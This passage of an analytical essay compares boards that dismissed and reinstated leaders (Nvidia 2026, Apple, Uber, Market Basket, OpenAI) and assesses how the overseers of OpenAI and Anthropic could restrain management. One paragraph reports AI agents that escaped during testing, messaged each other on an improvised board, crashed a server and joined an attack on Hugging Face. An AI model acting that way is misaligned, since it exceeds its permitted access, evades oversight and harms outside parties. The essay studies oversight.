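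These ties may explain why the board had never prepared for Huang's departure. They explain the reversal less well, because the same people had accepted his resignation and refused his offer to return. The share price and the government's involvement changed between 17 and 22 November, while the directors' friendships stayed the same.

Several critics thought the government's involvement was the worst part. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, called it "crony capitalism" and expected politicians to interfere more aggressively. An assurance about security would have left the directors free to decide. But once the president announced that he had convinced them, nobody outside the boardroom could tell whether they had judged Huang on his merits. Other companies might conclude that friendship with the White House protects a chief executive from the board.

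Fried replies that the government had already intervened through the leak that helped drive Huang out. If so, it would be inconsistent to condemn only the intervention that brought him back. But the leak would not make the later pressure harmless. Signals from Washington would have twice helped determine who ran Nvidia, which supports the critics' concern about how little control the directors had.

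Nvidia's directors probably had good reason to reconsider, but not to announce a final decision that weekend. They could have brought Huang back provisionally, decided his future after the committee reported, and published what the government had told them. This might have produced a smaller rally, but the investigation could still have led to his removal.

### When the duty is to public safety

Fried's first premise does not apply to an overseer whose duty is to the public. Suppose an AI laboratory has a safety committee that can block new models. Executives hide the results of a failed test, so the committee blocks a model that everyone expected to be profitable, and the company's shares fall by a quarter. A fall of that size was evidence that Nvidia's directors might have made a mistake, but here it mainly confirms that the model would have been profitable.

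The share price still has some relevance. If the company collapsed and its staff and technology passed to a less careful owner, the public could end up less safe. Microsoft's job offer created this difficulty for OpenAI's board. But the committee would have to judge that danger directly, because the share price also reflects lost profits, which are not the committee's concern. The shares might even rise on news that made the public less safe, such as an end to costly testing.

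The argument from new information does apply here. A safety committee should change its mind when the facts change, and it would lose trust if it blocked a model that new tests had cleared. But the new facts must be relevant to the committee's original reason for objecting. In this example, a successful second test would resolve the concern about the model but not the concern about executives who hide results. The committee should also be able to verify the new information. An official's private assurance that the model is harmless would be much weaker evidence than test results the committee's own experts could examine.

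Losing the power to discipline executives is a more serious concern when a company's models could be dangerous. Shareholders who dislike how Nvidia's board handled Huang can sell their shares, but people whom a dangerous model might harm have no similar way to protect themselves. Fried can weigh a breach of company rules against profits because, in his view, the rules exist for stockholders' benefit. Rules that require executives to report safety problems exist so that the committee can do its job as overseer. An executive who breaks them without consequence has weakened the committee's ability to judge every later model.

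Succession planning is at least as important for a safety overseer as for an ordinary board. Either will find it hard to remove an executive if nobody else can run the laboratory.

The premise about political pressure is the hardest to transfer. An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than for Nvidia's shareholders, so a body that serves the public has more reason to listen to it. But politicians may want a model released because it would help the economy before an election, much as they may want a central bank to cut interest rates. A safety committee could reasonably give weight to a written finding from the legally responsible agency, especially if the agency gave its reasons and others could challenge them. The committee should give much less weight to a telephone call from a president who owns shares in the company.

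Directors of a public benefit corporation would have to consider both kinds of argument. A $1 trillion fall in value would be a real cost, but they could not base their decision on it alone.

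## Boards that held and founders who lost

Within a day of Huang's reinstatement, newspapers were publishing lists of leaders who had come back, including Business Standard's *Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs* (2026) and *From Steve Jobs To Sam Altman* (Shrivastav, 2026), which listed five technology founders who had returned to the top. Altman's dismissal had prompted similar generalisations three years earlier. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023) reproduces a column from that week in which Dave Lee concluded that "the cult of the founder is alive and well in Silicon Valley". Such lists leave out the leaders who never returned, whose dismissals are soon forgotten.

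### How often boards dismiss leaders and take them back

Strategy&, the consulting arm of PwC, counted 89 forced departures of chief executives in 2018 among the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, or about 3.6% a year. That rate would produce nearly 900 forced departures in a decade. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these executives return within weeks. Even if ten of the 900 did, which would be several times the number of famous cases, only about 1% would have returned.

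The closest thing to a count is a 2020 study of "boomerang" chief executives by Christopher Bingham and colleagues in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. They found 167 at S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2017, and those companies' shares did markedly worse than those of companies with first-time chief executives. Many of the 167 had retired or moved on and came back years later at the board's invitation. Bob Iger, whom Business Standard includes in its list, returned to Disney in this way. The study therefore provides little evidence about boards that change their minds under pressure.

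Counts of forced departures probably also miss many dismissals. The economists Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen estimated in 2021 that poor performance causes 38% to 55% of all chief executive departures, far more than researchers usually classify as forced. If they are right, rapid reversals are an even smaller share of dismissals.

Founders often lose their posts. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups and reported in 2008 that half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, and that most of those had not left willingly. Most of the people counted in these figures were unknown to the public, and few of their employees would have resigned over them. A celebrated founder surely has a better chance of a rapid return, but no dataset shows how much better.

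### Apple in 1985

The investor Ron Conway compared Altman's dismissal with Apple's treatment of Steve Jobs, but Apple's board never reversed its decision about Jobs under pressure. Jobs had co-founded Apple in 1976, and in 1985 he was its chairman and the head of its Macintosh division. The chief executive was John Sculley, whom Jobs had helped recruit from PepsiCo two years earlier. Jobs was the largest shareholder, with about 11% of the shares, but his shares carried no extra votes.

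Jobs and Sculley fell out when Macintosh sales slumped after a strong start. The older Apple II still brought in most of the company's revenue. Jobs ran the Macintosh division, which was missing its targets, and Sculley was supposed to supervise him as a division head while answering to him as chairman. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Steve Jobs* (2011), Sculley told the directors in April that they must either let him replace Jobs as head of the division or find another chief executive. The directors spoke to each man separately and then backed Sculley unanimously.

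Sculley did not act at once, and Jobs used the delay to plan to remove him while he was on a trip to China. Jean-Louis Gassée, an Apple executive, warned Sculley, who cancelled the trip and confronted Jobs in front of the senior managers on 24 May. Sculley asked the managers to choose between him and Jobs, and they sided with Sculley. He then called the directors over the holiday weekend to confirm their support. On 31 May Apple announced a reorganisation that left Jobs as chairman with nothing to run.

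Apple's board sided with Sculley, although its personal ties favored Jobs. The directors included Mike Markkula, who had put up Apple's first substantial money and had been something of a mentor to Jobs, and Arthur Rock, a venture capitalist who had invested early. Both had known Jobs much longer than they had known Sculley. But they had also seen how Jobs managed people, and Sculley, their experienced chief executive, threatened to leave if they refused him.

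Jobs had few ways to reverse the decision. The early investors who might have campaigned for him were on the board and had just voted against him. Other shareholders were not sorry to see him go, and Isaacson reports that the share price rose almost 7% when he resigned as chairman in September. Apple had laid off about 1,200 people in June, roughly a fifth of its workforce, so it was a bad time for employees to threaten to leave. No larger company was offering to hire the Macintosh team.

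Jobs took five employees with him and founded NeXT, a computer company, with $7 million of his own money. Apple sued him over its confidential information and settled in January 1986. Jobs returned to Apple after it bought NeXT almost 11 years later. His later success is poor evidence that the directors were wrong to remove him in 1985, because he had not yet run a company by himself.

### Uber in 2017

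Uber's investors removed a founder they could not have outvoted. Travis Kalanick, who would lobby for Huang's return nine years later, had led the company since 2010. He and two allies on the board, Garrett Camp and Ryan Graves, held shares that carried ten votes each. In 2016 the investors had also agreed to add three seats to the eight-member board and let Kalanick fill them.

He had less voting power than people often assumed. In a later court filing, the venture capital firm Benchmark put his share at about 16% and its own at 20%. His security depended on his allies and on the three board seats, which he had left empty.

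In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company. Uber dismissed more than 20 people after an inquiry. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. In June Kalanick went on leave, shortly after his mother died in an accident.

On 20 June two Benchmark partners, Matt Cohler and Peter Fenton, met Kalanick at a hotel in Chicago and handed him a letter demanding his immediate resignation. First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital, Menlo Ventures and the fund manager Fidelity had also signed it. The New York Times reported that the five investors held more than a quarter of the shares and about 40% of the votes. They were ready to make their demand public if he did not agree by that evening, according to *Super Pumped* (2019) by the Times reporter Mike Isaac. Kalanick called the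 people he hoped would support him, argued over the terms for hours and resigned the same night.

The signatories could not legally force Kalanick to resign, but they could make it very hard for him to stay. Uber had lost about $2.8 billion in 2016 and would need to raise more money. New investors would have hesitated if five existing ones had publicly declared the chief executive unfit. Kalanick could have refused in the hope that the investors would not go public, since a public fight would also have reduced the value of their own shares. But after four months of scandal, he could not count on many people to take his side.

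The five investors fit the definition of an informal elite network just as well as Altman's supporters do. They knew one another through shared deals and acted within a day through a private meeting. Such networks therefore do not always protect founders. Venture investors in particular side with whoever they think will preserve the value of their shares.

More than 1,000 of Uber's roughly 12,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return. The petition failed, though it may have had more signatures than OpenAI had employees. Less than a tenth of the staff had signed, no company had offered to hire them as a group, and Kalanick had no new venture for them to join. A committee of managers ran Uber for ten weeks without a chief executive.

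#### The fight over board seats

Kalanick kept his formal rights after giving up his job. He appointed himself to one of the three empty seats and so remained a director. On 10 August Benchmark sued him in Delaware's Court of Chancery to cancel the extra seats, alleging that he had concealed serious misconduct at Uber when Benchmark agreed to them. Kalanick denied the allegations.

By then the investors were no longer united. The day after Benchmark sued, a group that included the venture capitalist Shervin Pishevar asked the firm to sell most of its shares and give up its board seat. At the end of August the judge put the lawsuit on hold and sent the dispute to arbitration. The directors had just chosen Dara Khosrowshahi, the head of the travel company Expedia, as chief executive. He was a compromise, since Benchmark had favoured Meg Whitman of Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Kalanick had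 favoured Jeffrey Immelt of General Electric.

On 29 September Kalanick filled his other two seats without consulting the board, choosing John Thain, the former Merrill Lynch chief, and Ursula Burns, whom Nadella would suggest for OpenAI's board six years later. The directors responded within four days by voting unanimously, with Kalanick's support, to abolish the extra votes and enlarge the board as part of a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank. Benchmark dropped its lawsuit when the deal closed in January 2018. Kalanick sold nearly a third of his shares in the deal for about $1.4 billion and left the board at the end of 2019.

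Removing Kalanick as chief executive took a day, but removing the rights that might have let him return took seven months and billions of dollars from SoftBank. If Uber's new leadership had failed during that time, he would still have had a board seat, two appointees and his extra votes to help him try to return.

### Market Basket in 2014 and 2025

Market Basket is a family-owned supermarket chain in New England with about 90 stores and more than 30,000 employees. Its directors dismissed the same chief executive twice. The first dismissal collapsed within weeks and the second has lasted, so Market Basket is the closest of these cases to a controlled comparison. J. Travis Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote the best record of both dismissals in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026). He based his findings on nearly 500 exhibits and the testimony of 11 witnesses.

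#### The revolt of 2014

Arthur T. Demoulas, a grandson of the founders, became chief executive in 2008. He ran the business well and thought he needed no help from a board. "There's only one boss in the company," he told the directors in 2012. Two branches of the family owned almost equal shares, so when one relative changed sides, Demoulas's cousins gained a majority of the votes. They replaced two directors, and in June 2014 the new board dismissed him for refusing to give it information or meet its members.

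Market Basket employees walked out in protest. Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers stopped delivering fresh food, according to Boston 25 News, and customers stayed away, partly out of sympathy and partly because the shelves were bare. Many suppliers refused to fill orders. In July, after the protest had begun, the company dismissed eight of the organisers, which made the others angrier. It lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy.

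Unlike OpenAI's employees, whom Microsoft had offered to hire, the supermarket's staff had no company offering them jobs. They threatened to ruin the business, and could do so because a supermarket loses its sales as soon as the lorries stop. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire joined the negotiations. In August the cousins, who had chosen the board, agreed to sell their 50.5% to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, which the buyers borrowed. The dispute ended with this change of ownership, whereas OpenAI's board reversed its own decision.

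Demoulas has always said that he had nothing to do with the walkout. Laster, the judge, did not believe him. He found that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins dismissed him. Laster compared Demoulas's role to that of Henry II, whose knights killed Thomas Becket without an order from him.

#### How the second board prepared

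After the buyout, each sister held about 20% of the company, Demoulas held 28%, and a trust for their children owned the rest. The sisters felt he shut them out. Between 2019 and 2023, they used their combined 61% to put three outside directors on the five-member board: Steven Collins, an investor; Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer; and Michael Keyes, who worked in property. Demoulas would not give Collins or Hachigian his mobile number and told them he did not use email.

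The three directors spent longer preparing than OpenAI's board did:

- In August 2024 they gave Demoulas a written list of requests. He was to produce budgets, seek approval for projects above $10 million, bring other managers to board meetings, stop celebrating the 2014 walkout and accept that his children would not automatically succeed him. A publicity campaign about the walkout began five days later.
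- In January 2025 he went round the table asking each director whether they would dismiss him. Hachigian then sounded out a possible interim chief executive. He and Collins also asked a recently retired executive whether there would be another boycott, and he doubted it.
- In April they heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. They also learned that he had paid staff a $15 million bonus in recognition of 2014 without telling the board.
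- They hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and three public relations firms. In May they formed a committee that excluded Demoulas's last ally on the board, Bill Shea, because they expected him to pass on their plans.

On 28 May the committee suspended Demoulas on full pay, along with his main lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law. The board said publicly that he had been planning a work stoppage, as Michigan Public's *Market Basket CEO is put on leave in new spat* (2025) reported.

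Demoulas's side tried to rouse the public again. His spokesperson set up a website that published contact details for the directors and sisters, some of whom received death threats. In August a column in The Boston Globe called for a boycott. Two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to win over employees, until the company obtained an injunction against them. The 2014 shutdown was not repeated. The board dismissed Demoulas on 9 September, after mediation failed, and a week later made the finance chief, Donald Mulligan, interim chief executive, according to Food Trade News' *Mulligan New Market Basket CEO; ‘Artie T’ Fired Amid Family Chaos* (2025).

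#### The Delaware ruling

The directors asked the Court of Chancery to confirm that the dismissal was valid, without waiting for Demoulas to sue. Demoulas (2025) responded with a counterclaim in *Defendant's Answer to Verified Complaint*. By the trial he no longer disputed the board's legal power to dismiss him, but argued that the directors had used it in bad faith to help his sisters win a family feud.

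Laster rejected this on 20 April 2026. The sisters had backed the removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Grocery Chain CEO Loses Fight With Sisters Over Ouster* (2026), and the three directors had listened to them. But directors may consult large shareholders if they then make up their own minds. Good financial results did not entitle Demoulas to keep his job, because a chief executive must also accept supervision.

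Two other parts of the ruling matter to any board that fears a counterattack. *There's Only One Boss* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, explains that some earlier Delaware cases seemed to require directors to warn a chief executive who had rights as a shareholder or director, so that he or she could use them to block the dismissal. Laster held that directors owe no such warning, although they must not actively deceive anyone. He also held that how much to investigate before acting is a matter of business judgment, so the board could respond to a credible risk of a walkout without proving it first.

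The ruling leaves some doubt about whether Demoulas was planning a second walkout. Hachigian admitted that he could not judge how reliable the reports were and had not tried to verify them. One came from Michael Kettenbach, a nephew whom Demoulas accused of wanting to advance his own career. Quinn Emanuel's investigators later interviewed 24 current and former employees and concluded that Demoulas had condoned such a plan and more likely organised it. But the firm was already advising the directors, and it represented them at the trial. The court had to decide only whether the directors honestly and rationally believed there was a danger of a walkout, and the evidence that they did is strong.

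Demoulas announced that he would not appeal. Boston 25 News reports that he still calls his removal a coup. His spokesperson said he would continue his efforts "to set right what has gone so wrong here". Days after the ruling, the company appointed a new president, operations director Casassa, who had started as a teenage bagger in 1976. It had not yet named a permanent chief executive, according to Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president after court upholds* (2026). Demoulas does not appear to have returned.

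#### What had changed since 2014

The most obvious difference is the timing of the suspensions. In 2014 the organisers were at work and in contact with the stores when the board dismissed Demoulas. In 2025 the board removed them on the same day as their leader and barred them from talking to staff. In terms of the threshold model, they were the people who would have acted first. They still tried to organise, but they were trespassing when they did.

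Demoulas's allies emphasise what the public heard. Joseph Schmidt, one of the suspended lieutenants, told GBH's *Without Artie T, Market Basket executives fear a culture shift* (2025) that the allegations had given the board a way to remove Demoulas without the outrage of 2014. This is plausible, because anyone who walked out would have seemed to confirm the accusation, and an employee who remembered the bare shelves of 2014 might have thought the board was protecting the company. Another ally predicted that the sisters would make Kettenbach chief executive, but the directors ruled out the whole next generation of the family. They promoted a former bagger, which made it harder to claim that outsiders were destroying the company's culture.

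Ownership had also changed. In 2014 the cousins were willing to sell, and a walkout could hasten the deal. The sisters had shown no wish to sell their 61%. Collins had since valued the business at $4.8 billion or more, so buying them out might have cost close to $3 billion before allowing for debt. Employees who stopped work in 2025 would have risked their wages with no obvious way to win.

### Six disputes compared

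| Case | Votes | Successor | Public reasons | Staff exit | Outside funder | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 1985 | Jobs held about 11% | Sculley, already chief executive | Reorganisation after weak sales | Five left with Jobs | None; Jobs used his own money | Seven weeks from board vote to loss of post | Left; returned after 11 years |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Rival relatives held 50.5% | Two outsiders as joint chief executives | Withholding information from the board | Mass walkout and boycott | Lenders, $1.6 billion | About two months to a deal | Reinstated |
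| Uber, 2017 | Five investors held about 40%; Kalanick had 16% plus allies | None for ten weeks | Months of public scandal | Petition, no mass exit | None for his return | Less than a day | Left for good |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nonprofit board had sole control | Two interim chiefs in three days | Lack of candour, no examples | Over 90% threatened to leave | Microsoft | Four days | Reinstated |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Sisters held 61% | Finance chief, after long planning | Alleged walkout plan | Attempts failed | None | 15 weeks from suspension to dismissal | Has not returned |
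| Nvidia, 2026 | Dispersed shareholders | Finance chief, no succession plan | Personal conduct and lack of candour | Petition, no sign of mass exit | None; president and markets applied pressure | 11 days | Reinstated |

Voting control predicts these outcomes poorly. OpenAI's directors had complete formal authority and lost. The majority owners of Market Basket also lost in 2014, while Uber's investors won with a minority of the votes. Speed does not predict the outcomes either, because the fastest and slowest removals both lasted. Clear public reasons may have helped at Uber, but Market Basket's board gave a specific reason in 2014 and its stores still emptied.

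Outside money fits the outcomes better. The leader had a funder in two of the three reinstatements and in none of the three lasting removals. The exception is Nvidia, where Huang needed nobody's money to return. The presence of a prepared successor also fits every case except Uber, if Colette Kress does not count as one. But Kress was a finance chief who stepped in at short notice, much as Mulligan did at Market Basket. The main difference is that Market Basket's directors had planned for months.

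The only factor that matches all six outcomes is whether the leader had the support of people whose departure was doing immediate damage or threatened to. The three leaders who returned had that support, from shoppers and lorry drivers, from researchers, or from shareholders selling Nvidia. At Apple and Uber the investors had turned against the founder, and at Market Basket in 2025 the staff kept working. This explanation is partly circular, because it is much easier after a dispute to say whose departure the company could not have survived. In May 2025, Market Basket's directors could not be sure that the stores would stay open.

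Six cases could not prove a cause even if the match were cleaner. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six leaders return, so a yes-or-no factor present in three cases by luck has a one-in-20 chance of matching the outcomes perfectly in the expected direction. With seven unrelated factors, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (19/20)⁷, or about 30%. The risk of a false pattern is probably higher, because anyone drawing up such a table already knows the outcomes and can adjust the categories to fit.

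The six cases are not independent, since Market Basket's directors planned the second dismissal around what had gone wrong in the first. They are also unrepresentative, because all six became famous and a dismissal that provoked no resistance would not have made the list. Even the two Market Basket disputes, which involved the same company and the same man, differed in ownership, preparation, timing and public message. A better test, which nobody appears to have run, would take every forced departure of a founder over a decade, record who threatened to leave before the outcome was known, and then count how many founders returned.

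## What the overseers of AI laboratories can do in December 2026

Formal authority determines who can start a dispute, although voting control did not predict who won the six disputes. A charity holds most of this authority at OpenAI, and a trust shares it with the founders at Anthropic. Google owns DeepMind outright, and Meta and SpaceX each have a founder who controls the votes. Governments have also gained some influence over these companies through a voluntary accord with the White House and new powers for the European Commission.

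### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, Stokel-Walker reports, but its control comes from special Class N shares and does not depend on the size of that stake.

Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors while it holds the Class N shares, and it can also remove them. The memorandum describes only the power to appoint as "sole", so its wording would allow someone else to remove a director too, though only the Foundation could choose the replacement. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. The Delaware Department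 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments. As in 2023, OpenAI's investors cannot elect its directors.

These powers would matter most if the two boards disagreed, but almost the same people sit on both. Until September 2026 Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps choose the directors who supervise him. If the company's board refused to dismiss him, the Foundation's directors, who are nearly the same people, would have to vote to replace themselves.

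Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. A customer has good reason to want a safe product, but may also want new models on time.

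The Foundation has its own financial stake in the company, which Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion. A 10% fall in the company's value would therefore cost the Foundation about $20 billion, or 20 times the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. To remove the temptation to protect this stake, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation. The rule is hard to enforce because a director worried about the company's value can sincerely argue that the mission needs a well-funded company.

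### The committee that can halt a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses new models and recommends safeguards. Altman, as chief executive, or a designated alternative then decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the Safety and Security Committee intervenes. OpenAI set up this committee of directors in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) said it had the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

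The memorandum kept the committee on the nonprofit's board, where it already was, instead of moving it to the new company, and wrote its powers into an agreement with a public official. The committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks, and can halt the model's release even if it passes the company's own risk thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told the radio station KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

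OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right to approve is stronger than a right to halt, because a divided committee can hold up a release by doing nothing if the company needs its approval, whereas a majority must agree to confront the company to order a halt. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety matter. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which right applies to an ordinary release.

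Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had formally requested the delay of a model on two occasions. He said that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that an AI laboratory's overseers have affected a release. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Delaying a release briefly hurts a company far less than blocking it, so the company may have gone along only because the committee has not yet asked for anything that would hurt it much.

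#### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive. This access gives him no advantage over the directors if executives keep the whole board uninformed, which was the main complaint of OpenAI's former directors.

In September 2026 the Foundation gave him a new colleague, Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. Christiano was a candidate for the old board's vacant seat in 2023 and one of Anthropic's first trustees. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a Foundation director, a member of the safety committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the federal agency that evaluates AI models, but takes no part there in any model evaluations or matters concerning OpenAI.

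Jordan News reports in *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* that Christiano has said the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to have chosen him. His appointment also gave the Foundation a second director who does not serve on the company's board, just before the attorneys general's late-October deadline.

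Kolter and Christiano may still be in the minority. When OpenAI announced the committee's membership in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If those three still serve, directors who sit on the company's board have three of the committee's five votes.

#### Staff and information

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation could give the committee staff without anyone's permission. Under the memorandum, the company must provide whatever staff, technology and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's judgment prevails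 if the two disagree. But people on loan from the company might worry about their careers there, so the committee would also need some staff who do not expect to return to the company.

The committee's strongest power is to halt a release, but that could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the AI agents escaped during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but it can do so only if it knows what is happening. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. About 700 agents later took part in the attack.

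There is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about these warnings at the time. If nobody did, the committee was uninformed, like the directors who learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. If someone did, it failed to stop the tests. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

Under the memorandum, the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The memorandum contains no explicit veto, so an attorney general who objected would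 have to rely on the state's general powers over charities.

A 21-day delay would be valuable in a crisis. Altman was back within four days and Huang within 11. Having to hold a coalition together for three weeks would give regulators, courts and the coalition's own members more time to reconsider. But the four triggers do not include dismissing or reinstating a chief executive, or replacing the directors, so a repeat of November 2023 could be over before California had any right to be notified. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover the replacement of most of the board.

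A large employer can pressure state officials by threatening to leave, much as staff can pressure a board by threatening to quit. In September 2025, while the two attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. According to the memorandum, the company generates thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state. The first commitment in the memorandum is to keep both headquarters there.

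The terms of the agreement may also change. A scholar who studies the two companies' structures told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company struggled to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because, it explained, the law on public benefit corporations makes directors directly accountable only to stockholders. In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

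Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that it filed on 26 October before its stock market launch, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
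| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's Class T share lets it fill four of the seven board seats, and the founders have no vote on those four. The founders' Class F share controls the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that selling more shares to the public does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so if all seven founders remain, Dario and Daniela Amodei need at least two others to agree with them. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows that of the Class A shareholders.

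The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If it wanted to stop a model or dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, it would have to persuade the directors it had elected, or replace them with people who agreed. Either step would take longer than a single vote, and the founders and staff could use the time to organise.

It is also unclear who decides on a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's committee has a clearer right to halt a release, while Anthropic's trust is more separate from the company it oversees.

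#### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's stockholders have always had some way to overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the rules have been hard to establish. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that checks claims automatically, describes two routes under the 2023 charter in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. From November 2024, one required 85% of stockholders' votes. The other required, among other things, the consent of 75% of the founders' voting stock. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops found nothing in the latest charter that let stockholders override the trust without its consent (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

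The stock market launch changed the balance again. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. If so, the people who could legally defeat Anthropic's overseers are much like those who defeated OpenAI's in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's could vote, and would have a financial reason to do so if a decision by the trust caused the shares to fall.

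The rule also protects the trust, since the founders cannot overrule it without the employees. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated concern for safety, and they might support trustees who had a convincing case. The trustees would need to explain themselves to the staff quickly, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

#### The trustees

According to an Anthropic announcement, existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", and trustees may not hold a financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, loops reports, so trustees can remove a colleague by not re-electing them. Choosing their own members protects trustees from shareholders but also means that nobody outside the trust can vote to replace them if they are passive.

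*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trust had four members and one vacancy in October 2026. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health charity. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. They have had distinguished careers and seem unlikely to need Anthropic's approval. But none specializes in AI safety, as Christiano did, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than a safety body. The members will need expert help to challenge the company's engineers.

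The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who are barred from holding a financial stake in the company can still hope for a well-paid job there later, and that hope gives them a reason to avoid quarrels with its executives.

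#### Whether the trust has opposed management

No public record shows the trust opposing Anthropic's management or removing a director. Its visible acts are appointments, such as Narasimhan's in April 2026. Trustees could disagree with management in private, since they also advise the company's leaders and receive advance notice of certain important actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The public evidence is consistent with a trust that agrees with management, one that persuades management in private, or one that is too weak to oppose it.

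The trust has at times left some of its power unused. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, stepped down in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty in early October. Only the trust could have filled it. During those months the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others, and the charter generally let the chief executive break a tie. The trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to for about five months before the largest share sale in the company's history.

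The prospectus also gives executives a formal role in choosing directors. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. She also chairs the board. The trust still has the final say over its own four seats but may find it harder to look for candidates the founders do not already know.

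Once most of the founders have left and their Class F share has gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors, each serving three years. Investors will then need longer to replace directors, and the trust will probably be the strongest body at Anthropic. Until then, the trust shares power with the founders, the people it is most likely to need to restrain.

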